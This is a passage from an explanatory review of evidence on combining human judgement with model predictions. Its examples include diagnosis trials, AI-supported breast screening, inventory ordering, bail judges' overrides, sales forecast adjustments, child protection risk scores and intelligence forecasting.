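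The kidney specialists lost most of their potential gain by rejecting good advice. In 93 of the 178 cases where a participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the participant stayed wrong. Only one right answer out of 69 became wrong after a bad suggestion. If the participants had accepted every good suggestion and kept all their right answers, they would have been right about nine times in ten, well above GPT-5's score. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found a similar reluctance, with individual physicians correcting 35% to 47% of their mistakes after AI advice.

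The dermatologists rejected 61 of the 171 correct suggestions that could have fixed a mistake, and followed 17 of the 48 wrong suggestions that contradicted a right answer. They were much more likely to give up a right answer when they judged that a cited source supported the assistant's wrong one.

In the kidney trial, participants in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before seeing any suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the group that had no AI. The gap could be due to chance or to experience, since the AI group had a median of 10 years of experience and the other group had 15. But people who know that help is coming may also think less hard about their first answer. If so, the many studies that compare answers before and after advice exaggerate its benefit.

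The "model alone" scores also depended on human work, because somebody had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them up as a case with one main diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that real clinical information is fragmented and noisy, and they do not think their results can justify replacing doctors. The trials show that many doctors read a well-prepared case less accurately than a model does, but they do not measure who would do better at a bedside, where part of the work is deciding what to ask.

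### Screening for breast cancer

The largest completed trial of AI in screening used a model to decide how many radiologists would read each woman's X-rays. The trial took place within Sweden's national breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each examination. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a commercial model gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

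If about a tenth of the women scored 10, this division reduced the readings needed per woman from 2 to 1.1, or by 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44%, and 29% more cancers detected.

Finding more cancers is an ambiguous result, because some would never have caused harm. The final report of the trial, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), therefore looked at interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. Many of these were missed at screening or grew quickly. Among 105,934 women randomly divided into two groups, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

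The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 11, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result by calling it a 12% cut. The trial found that the AI-supported system was *non-inferior*, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. That is still valuable, because radiologists did only slightly more than half as much reading.

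The trial compared two ways of using radiologists, one with a model and one without. It did not test synergy, because no group of women had their X-rays read by the model alone. It avoids two weaknesses of the experiments on written cases, because the patients were real and the interval cancers came to light regardless of what the radiologists or the model had concluded.

In November, Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported that England had begun a larger trial. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

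### Ordering stock

One of the clearest positive results comes from a classroom experiment on managing stock. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people played a game in which they repeatedly ordered a product while demand changed. Unsold goods cost money to store, and customers who found the product out of stock did not come back to buy it later. The demand figures came from a clothing company's real sales.

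The players had help from a standard formula and, in some rounds, from the language model Gemini 3 Flash. The formula uses past demand to set a target stock, then subtracts what is on the shelf and what is in transit. If the target is 500, with 100 on the shelf and 300 in transit, the formula gives an order of 100. If the 300 were lost on the way, the shop needs 400, but the formula still counts the lost goods as in transit.

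A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever having anything left over.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People who saw both kinds of advice and made the final decision scored about 10% higher than the better of the two baselines, the person and the language model, each advised by the formula. The "human alone" therefore already had a machine's help, which probably made this baseline harder to beat, since the formula's advice is unlikely to have made people worse on average.

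Baek and colleagues also asked whether individual people benefited. A group can show synergy on average even if weak players simply copy the model and strong ones ignore it, so that nobody does better than they or the model would have done alone. No player handled the same product both with and without the language model, so the researchers compared the spread of scores. Let F_a(t) be the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the model's is at most t, and F_b(t) the share whose score with the model is at most t. Then

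share who truly gained ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t)

If 70% of people could reach at most 0.5 without collaborating, but only 30% stay at or below 0.5 when they collaborate, at least 40% must have gained. For the three products in the game, the estimated minimum share of people who gained was 60%, 30% and 36%.

The last two figures are less reliable than they look because each group contained only about 20 people. Even two identical groups of that size would typically differ by 15 to 20 points somewhere in the range. The average individual gain was also clearly positive for only one of the three products. The evidence for synergy across the group as a whole is much stronger.

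The players' changes to the model's orders suggest how they improved the results. They ordered more when shipments had disappeared and the model had not accounted for the loss, reacted to sudden jumps in demand, and ordered fewer blazers in summer. The language model could also do these things, and sometimes did, but not always on the same occasions as the players. The players also saw the result of each order before placing the next. This fits Berger and colleagues' hypothesis about feedback but does not test it.

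How much control players had also mattered. When they could only send the model written guidance every four periods, they did no better than the model alone. A stronger model might follow guidance more reliably, but it might also leave people less to correct. The experiment used a small, fast Google model from an earlier generation than the current one, so it does not show that people would still improve on the best systems.

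### Pooling answers, giving advice and dividing cases

The studies organise the work differently, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person received the model's output and then decided. The Swedish trial divided the work, and other researchers have used a fixed rule to combine separate human and model answers.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used such a rule to combine 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, which physicians had already given for 2,133 written cases, with lists from five language models. No physician read a model's advice. The mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians and single models, as one would expect of a group, but they were also more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. Physicians often had the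 correct diagnosis when the models missed it, and vice versa. Berger and colleagues make the broader claim that synergy is well documented whenever independent judgements are combined statistically.

The way human and model judgments are combined can matter more than the skill of either, as a hypothetical hospital shows. The hospital has 1,000 yes-or-no cases, of which 800 are routine and 200 are unusual. Doctors get 85% of the routine cases and 80% of the unusual ones right, while the model gets 95% of the routine cases and 50% of the unusual ones right. Within each kind of case, the mistakes of the doctors and the model are all independent of one another.

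| Arrangement | Right answers | Readings by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 840 | 1,000 |
| Model alone | 860 | 0 |
| One doctor with advice, who follows it in half of the disagreements | 850 | 1,000 |
| Model takes the routine cases, a doctor the unusual ones | 920 | 200 |
| Majority vote of two doctors and the model | 932 | 2,000 |

The doctor with advice does worse than the model alone, although the two get 920 right when they divide the cases. A doctor with advice could also reach 920 by following the model on every routine case and ignoring it on every unusual one. But the doctor would have to recognise the kind of case each time, and follow the model even when it contradicted a confident opinion. The kidney specialists' behaviour suggests that few people do this. Dividing the cases means choosing between doctor and model only once for each kind of case, based on records of which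 is usually right.

Dividing cases works only if someone can sort them in advance. If a quarter of the unusual cases go to the model by mistake, the total falls to 905. The Swedish system limited this risk by having at least one radiologist read every examination, so the model's score determined only whether a second radiologist read it too.

Few experiments have yet tested dividing a task between people and AI directly. The 2024 review found only three that assigned the parts in advance, with an average g of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better team performance relative to both people alone and the better of people or AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because they examined many factors and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

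Baek and colleagues found the same advantage, and its limits, in dividing work between a language model and a formula. They ran 1,320 simulated inventory problems without people. When deliveries were reliable, the best method was to have the language model estimate demand and the formula calculate the order. When a quarter of all orders never arrived, that method scored 0.218, compared with 0.385 when the language model saw the formula's advice and made the final decision. The formula could not detect lost shipments, so the mistake went uncorrected when it calculated the final order.

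One advantage of pooling by rule over giving advice is that each side answers before seeing the other's answer. A doctor who has read a model's diagnosis may start to see the signs that support it, and the two opinions are then no longer independent. Fatigue and offence also can't affect how a rule combines the answers. But pooling saves no work, since every judge has to read every case, and the theorem by Peng and colleagues means it is risky without records of past cases.

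Neither a pooling rule nor a division of cases can respond to something its designers did not foresee. In the stock game, the players knew when a shipment was overdue and could order more that week. A fixed rule would have kept giving the model's order its usual weight.

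## What happens when analysts combine a model's numbers with qualitative judgement?

Analysts often change a model's number because of something they have read or heard, similar to how the players in the stock game changed the language model's orders. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how often these changes help.

Paul Meehl started the argument in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting from facts about a person. In the first, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the second, a formula combines them, so everyone who applies it gets the same answer. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an early comparison. College counsellors predicted new students'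 grades from an interview, an eight-page questionnaire and many test scores. A formula used only two of the facts they had, an aptitude score and the student's high-school record. It did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

Meehl found about 20 studies comparing formulas with experts, and the formula did at least as well in all of them. By 1996 there were 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. A clear difference was one like 60% right versus 50%. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

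In most of these studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The many ties probably arose because the experts weighed the facts inconsistently, which cancelled the benefit of their extra information.

Grove and Meehl argue that one cannot simply use both a formula and expert judgement, because the two sometimes disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee disagrees, somebody still has to admit or reject the applicant. This is a good argument for yes-or-no decisions, but an analyst who works with probabilities can combine two forecasts into a third. Also, the 136 studies compared formulas with experts who had no formula to start from.

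### Broken legs

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor tells us that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. A *broken-leg case* is one in which a person knows a rare, decisive fact that the model does not take into account. The model could hardly have learned to use such a fact, because its records contain too few examples of it.

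It is hard for analysts to overrule the formula in these cases and no others. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts. A broken leg makes it wrong in 10 of them, and it is right in 80% of the other 990.

| The expert overrules | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 792 |
| The 10 broken-leg cases | 802 |
| The 10 broken-leg cases and 90 ordinary ones | 748 |

The expert in the last row has found every broken leg and still does worse than the formula alone. Each needless override loses 0.6 right answers on average, so 17 of them wipe out the gain from finding the broken legs. A special fact justifies an override only if it makes the formula more likely to be wrong than right. Here the fact would have to raise the formula's chance of error from 20% to over 50%, and few facts are that informative.

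Experts who may overrule a formula have several reasons to find too many "broken legs", or unusual facts that seem to justify overruling it. They know so many details about each case that almost any case can look exceptional. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, add that people can explain nearly every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. They repeat a story about the day in 2003 when Saddam Hussein's capture was reported. A business channel used the capture to explain a rise in US government bond prices, and half an hour later used it to explain a fall.

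People may also stop listening to a formula after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still better than they are. This is usually called *algorithm aversion*, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) contrasts it with studies in which laypeople gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Many experts never find out that an override was needless. For example, a judge who jails a defendant against a formula's advice cannot learn whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

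### Judges who overrule a risk score

American bail decisions provide some of the best evidence on overrides. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' decisions with the ranking of a machine-learning model that the judges had not seen, and concluded that the judges' main problem seemed to be treating noise as signal.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received a report on each defendant. The report scored the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. The judges often overruled the recommendation. Because the law allows them to consider only these two risks, the researchers could measure the overrides against a single aim.

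A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did, starting with those at lowest risk. The effect of a judge's discretion is then

Δ = M_judge − M_algorithm

where each M is the share of released defendants who go on to misbehave. A judge who overrules the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, and otherwise keeps to its ranking, has a Δ of zero. If she ranks defendants worse than the algorithm does, her Δ is positive.

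Nobody can observe M_algorithm directly, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the defendants whom one judge jailed resemble some of those whom a more lenient judge released. The researchers used the lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if the jailed defendants had been released. This estimate matters a great deal, because under the best and worst assumptions about the jailed defendants, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could be worse than the algorithm. The main findings, however, held under several ways of making the estimate.

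On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they must have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable benefit.

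The two groups of judges had similar backgrounds, except that fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement, so a court could not have identified the better ones from their CVs. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls a finding of this kind from 62 judges suggestive, and a tenth of 62 is only about six people.

A judge may follow a recommendation without agreeing with it. Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake, because some of it would fall on the algorithm.

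Overrides are harder to judge where the law allows several aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. But a sentence is also a punishment, so a judge who departs from the score may be weighing something the score was not meant to measure.

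### Managers who change a sales forecast

Companies that make or sell thousands of products usually use a statistical program to forecast demand for each one, and managers then change some of the numbers. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 such forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer, all based in Britain. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the errors in detail.

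| Manufacturers' changes | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward (4,013) | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward (3,392) | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Managers who lowered a forecast usually had a good reason. Those who raised one improved the typical forecast slightly but made a few enormous mistakes, which increased the average error. About a third of the upward changes should have been downward. The researchers blame optimism, since managers made many of the upward changes because they expected a planned promotion to succeed.

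The measure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because percentage errors can be larger for forecasts that are too high than for those that are too low. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of zero is wrong by 100%, while a forecast of 400 is wrong by 300%. But the downward changes also did better on median error, which is less sensitive to extremes. Together, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. The figures in the table imply that allowing only downward changes would have reduced it by about 9.

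Large upward changes also went in the right direction more often than small ones, 74% of the time compared with 55%. Fildes and Goodwin think managers need to be sure of their facts before they risk a large change in front of their bosses, while small changes are often tinkering. A consultant told them that review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before everyone gets tired.

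Forecasts can be more accurate when a manager and a model make them separately and the two are then combined. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) studied five business forecasting problems, and in all five the combination was more accurate than either forecast alone. Its R², the share of variation explained, was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better single forecast. The paper also assessed a simple rule of thumb, giving the model and the manager equal weight.

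Fildes and colleagues tried the same rule on their manufacturers. For upward changes in a later set of forecasts, the median error was 21.7% with the managers' figure and 18.1% with the average of that figure and the program's forecast. But these managers had seen the program's forecast before they changed it. If the program forecasts 100 and the manager raises that to 140, the average is 120, so averaging halves the manager's change. Halving helps when people overreact, as these managers did to good news. It did not help reliably with downward changes, which were often too small already.

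*Man vs. Model?* (1990), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that economic forecasters who adjusted their models improved the forecasts more often than not, though with important exceptions.

### Workers who knew what the score left out

The clearest recent success comes from child protection in the United States, where teams of about five social workers have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose which of 4,681 cases came with a risk score from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years, using past child-welfare records that the workers could also look up. The workers did not have to consult or follow the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

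Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score. The workers chose different families to investigate, but did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them the work of piecing together a family's history, so they talked more about what the caller had just reported and whether the family's circumstances had changed.

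This is good evidence that the score helped the workers. The evidence that the workers improved on the score is weaker, because no group of families had their cases decided by the algorithm alone. Grimon and Mills used two indirect methods to estimate how such a group would have fared, and both suggested that workers with the score did better than the algorithm alone would have. They stress that the workers had information of their own and knew what information the algorithm used. The workers also had to decide whether a visit would help, whereas the score estimated how much danger a child was in.

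University advisers seem to use private information in a similar way. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, analysed 5,269 meetings between students and advisers at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of failing. They tested whether each of 20 kinds of help, such as sending a student to a careers counsellor, was related to the student's later results in a way that the data available to an algorithm could not explain. Five kinds were, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. These five made up about two-thirds of all the help given, and the advisers' notes mention money troubles and personal circumstances that no database held.

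That relation is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. An adviser who sends struggling students to a counsellor will produce it even if the counsellor does no good, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone are not enough to determine whether expertise is present. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole, has the same weakness. It found that parolees reoffended less when officers supervised them more closely than an algorithm recommended. The officers may have picked the right people, but closer supervision might have reduced reoffending just as much for anyone.

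### Adding reports to a forecast

The social workers knew that the score came from old records and that the phone call was new. An analyst who adds reports to a forecast likewise needs to know what the forecast is based on and whether the reports are new information. Suppose that unrest breaks out in 10% of districts in a typical month. The model gives one district a 30% chance, and the analyst has reports from local contacts that a strike is coming. Such reports are three times as common before unrest as before a quiet month.

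The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it will not happen. If the reports are new to the model, then

combined odds = model's odds × 3

If a model gives an event a 30% probability, the odds are 3 to 7. An analyst whose evidence triples those odds should raise them to 9 to 7, or 56%. But if the model has already used that evidence, perhaps because its inputs include local news, the probability should stay at 30%.

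| What the analyst combines | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate and reports, without the model | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Model and reports that are new to it | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| Model and reports that it has already used | 3 to 7 | 30% |

Averaging does badly when the analyst's evidence is new to the model. The analyst's own forecast, from the base rate and the reports, is 25%, and averaging it with the model's 30% gives 27.5%. But the model and the reports are separate reasons to expect unrest, so together they should give a higher figure than either does alone. The average is too low because both forecasts start from the same 10% base rate, and averaging them gives each side's evidence less than its full weight. Averaging works much better when the model and the analyst rely mostly on the same evidence but make different errors in interpreting it.

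Real cases usually fall in between. If the model has already used half of what the reports contain, so that only a factor of √3 is new, the answer is 43%. The analyst therefore has to find out what information went into the model's number. A list of the model's inputs and the date when its data end would provide much of the answer. HydraNet, the conflict model that uses only records of past violence, has no data on a planned strike, but its data may well include the clashes that led to it. Developers can also rerun a model without last month's events and see how far the forecast falls.

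The reports may also overlap with one another. Three contacts who heard the same rumour in the same market are one source, so tripling the odds for each of them would wrongly raise the forecast from 30% to 92%.

### Weights, definitions, words and stories

Even an analyst who knows exactly what the model used has to decide how much the reports should change the estimate. The factor of three in the example is hard to justify. A model's weights come from thousands of past cases, but hardly anyone has recorded how often such reports came before unrest and how often no unrest followed. A colleague who thought the reports only doubled the odds would arrive at 46%, and one who thought they multiplied the odds by five would arrive at 68%.

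The two sides may also be forecasting different things. A model's developers might define unrest as at least one death from political violence in the district, while the contacts use the word for strikes and roadblocks. Even accurate reports of a coming strike might then barely change the chance of the event the model predicts.

In the study of demand forecasts, upward changes by the retailer's managers roughly doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. The managers were often estimating how much stock the shops needed so that they would rarely run out, which is more than the expected demand. They called both numbers "forecasts" and didn't notice that they were confusing the two. Fildes and Goodwin warn that a colleague could easily mistake one for the other, and they recommend forecasting the most likely demand first and then deciding how much extra to hold.

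Words for probability cause similar confusion. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent of the CIA asked the people who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. So if a model gives 30% and an analyst writes "a serious possibility", readers can't tell whether the two agree.

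Finally, a vivid story can lead analysts to give a model's number too little weight. A report that dockworkers will march on Friday because the price of bread has doubled is easier to picture than "30%". Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less probable, because the dockworkers could also march on another day or for another reason. The judges who jailed low-risk defendants after hearing about somebody else's violent crime probably made a related mistake when they let one vivid case outweigh a score based on thousands of less memorable ones.

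### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have tried to make words like "likely" more precise by tying them to fixed ranges of probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for American agencies, defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45%, "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55%, and "likely" as 55 to 80%. In the unrest example, the forecast is "unlikely" if the model has already used the contacts' reports and "likely" if it has not. An official who saw only the word would not know that it depended on whether the model had used those reports.

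Fixed scales also differ between countries. On the British scale, 43% is a "realistic possibility", while on the American one it is "unlikely".

The American directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. A model's forecast has features of both. Like a source, it comes from outside and may be unreliable, but it is also a judgement based on records that the analyst may have read. If the analyst lists it as a separate source alongside those records, a reader will count the same evidence twice.

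Most research on AI in intelligence work has asked analysts for their opinions. Dorton and Harper, in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022), collected incidents in which intelligence professionals had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. The most common factors were the tool's performance and how well the professionals could explain its output, but trust also depended on the people who had built the tool or used its results. *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), examined what British analysts need in order to trust machine learning. A later CETaS report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), focused on the senior officials who read the analysts' work and recommended giving them a plain assessment first, with technical detail available to those who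 want it.

Toniolo and colleagues, in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (2023), asked experts to evaluate CISpaces, a program that helps analysts lay out the arguments for and against competing hypotheses. The layout could show when a model's number and a contact's report are based on the same event.

These studies measure what analysts think, and none shows that analysts' forecasts became more accurate. The difference matters because people in other experiments often preferred the explanations that helped them least. Accuracy is hard to study because of secrecy and a shortage of clear outcomes. Analysts write many intelligence assessments without stating what would prove them wrong.

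### Forecasts of conflict and world events

Public forecasting tournaments avoid both problems by asking precise questions and scoring the answers. The largest test of mixed forecasts was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the American intelligence agencies' research arm organised. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin et al., 2023) describes one entry. Over eight months, 1,085 people answered 398 questions on subjects such as conflict and disease, and some of them could see forecasts from statistical models. The system that combined people and models was more accurate than a baseline of people alone. This comparison establishes augmentation, but synergy would require the system to beat the models alone as well.

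Later experiments replaced the statistical models with language models. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of an assistant. Those with a strong model were 24 to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical forecasts. The benefit was about as large when the researchers had told the strong model to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, so some of the gain probably came from having to think the question through with an assistant.

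*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) compared two ways of combining human and machine forecasts. GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17 to 28% more accurate when they revised their forecasts after seeing the median forecast of a human crowd. A plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than these revisions, just as a fixed blend had been more accurate than the managers' adjustments.

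These models are now several generations old. In 2025 results from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of people and language models, expert forecasters with outstanding records still outperformed the best models, but the gap was shrinking. As it closes, people can improve on a model's forecast only if they have information the model lacks. Local contacts may still provide that for questions about a particular district, but a model probably already has the same information as an analyst on questions that anyone could research online.

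Forecasting tournaments cover elections, prices and epidemics as well as war, so a good overall score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting war. Developers of conflict models mostly compare them with other models, so HydraNet's advantage over VIEWS does not show whether an analyst who knows the country could improve on either.

### Making overrides more accurate

The simplest remedy is for analysts to write down their own forecast before they see the model's. This keeps the two forecasts independent and leaves a record of both. But people who have committed to an answer tend to defend it, as many of the doctors did when they rejected a model's good advice. The analyst's forecast is therefore most useful if a rule, or a colleague who made neither forecast, combines it with the model's. Analysts should also write down the evidence behind their forecast, because otherwise nobody can tell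 whether to average the two numbers or multiply the odds.

A second remedy is to require a reason for each override. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for changes, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Most of their systems had a place for notes, but when the researchers asked about past changes, the managers could not explain them from what they had written. Fildes and colleagues suggest choosing each reason from a standard list. In a free-text box, people can easily write the kind of story that could be told about any graph. A list would discourage changes made without a reason, expose double counting when two people raise a forecast because of the same promotion, and let a company find out which reasons tend to be good ones.

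A third approach is to turn qualitative judgements into inputs for the formula. Grove and Meehl point out that a formula can use a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" as easily as a test score. They describe a 1941 study in which a formula predicted how 343 people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The formula combined 30 ratings, many of them impressions that psychiatrists had formed during their ordinary work. It put about 81% of the patients in the correct category out of five, while the psychiatrists' own predictions were right for about 45%. The staff also rated the outcomes, which if anything should have favoured their predictions. The psychiatrists had evidently noticed useful things about their patients but combined them badly when making predictions.

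An agency could do the same with its contacts' reports by rating each on a few fixed questions, such as whether the source saw the event in person. The better bail judges considered defendants' mental health and money, which suggests facts a court might add to its risk score. However, a formula can learn how much weight to give each answer only from past cases rated in the same way, and coups are too rare to provide enough of them. People would also still need to override the formula at times, because nobody can list every rare but decisive fact, such as a broken leg, in advance.

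The last remedy is to score the overrides themselves, which requires keeping both the model's forecast and the analyst's. A common score is the squared error

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An analyst who raises 30% to 56% scores 0.19 instead of 0.49 if unrest follows, and 0.31 instead of 0.09 if it does not. Lower is better, so over many such changes the analyst comes out ahead if unrest follows more than 43% of the time.

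With enough scores, an organisation can correct people's changes instead of forbidding them. Fildes and colleagues used past records to estimate how much weight each company's changes deserved. On the manufacturers' later forecasts, this lowered the average error of upward changes from 42.5% to 32.9%. The program's forecasts had an average error of 32.3%, so the correction removed most of the error that those changes had added. The correction made little difference to downward changes, which the managers had already judged well. A cruder rule that discarded the smaller half of all changes did not help overall, because many small downward changes had been in the right direction.

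Scores could also identify people like the successful tenth of judges, whom a court could trust with more discretion. But someone who is right in 60% of disagreements with a model needs about 150 scored overrides to have a good chance of showing that this is more than luck. A demand planner can reach that number in a few months, and a bail judge perhaps in a year. An analyst who covers a single country may not reach it in a career, so an agency would have to pool the overrides of many analysts and learn which kinds of reason to trust.
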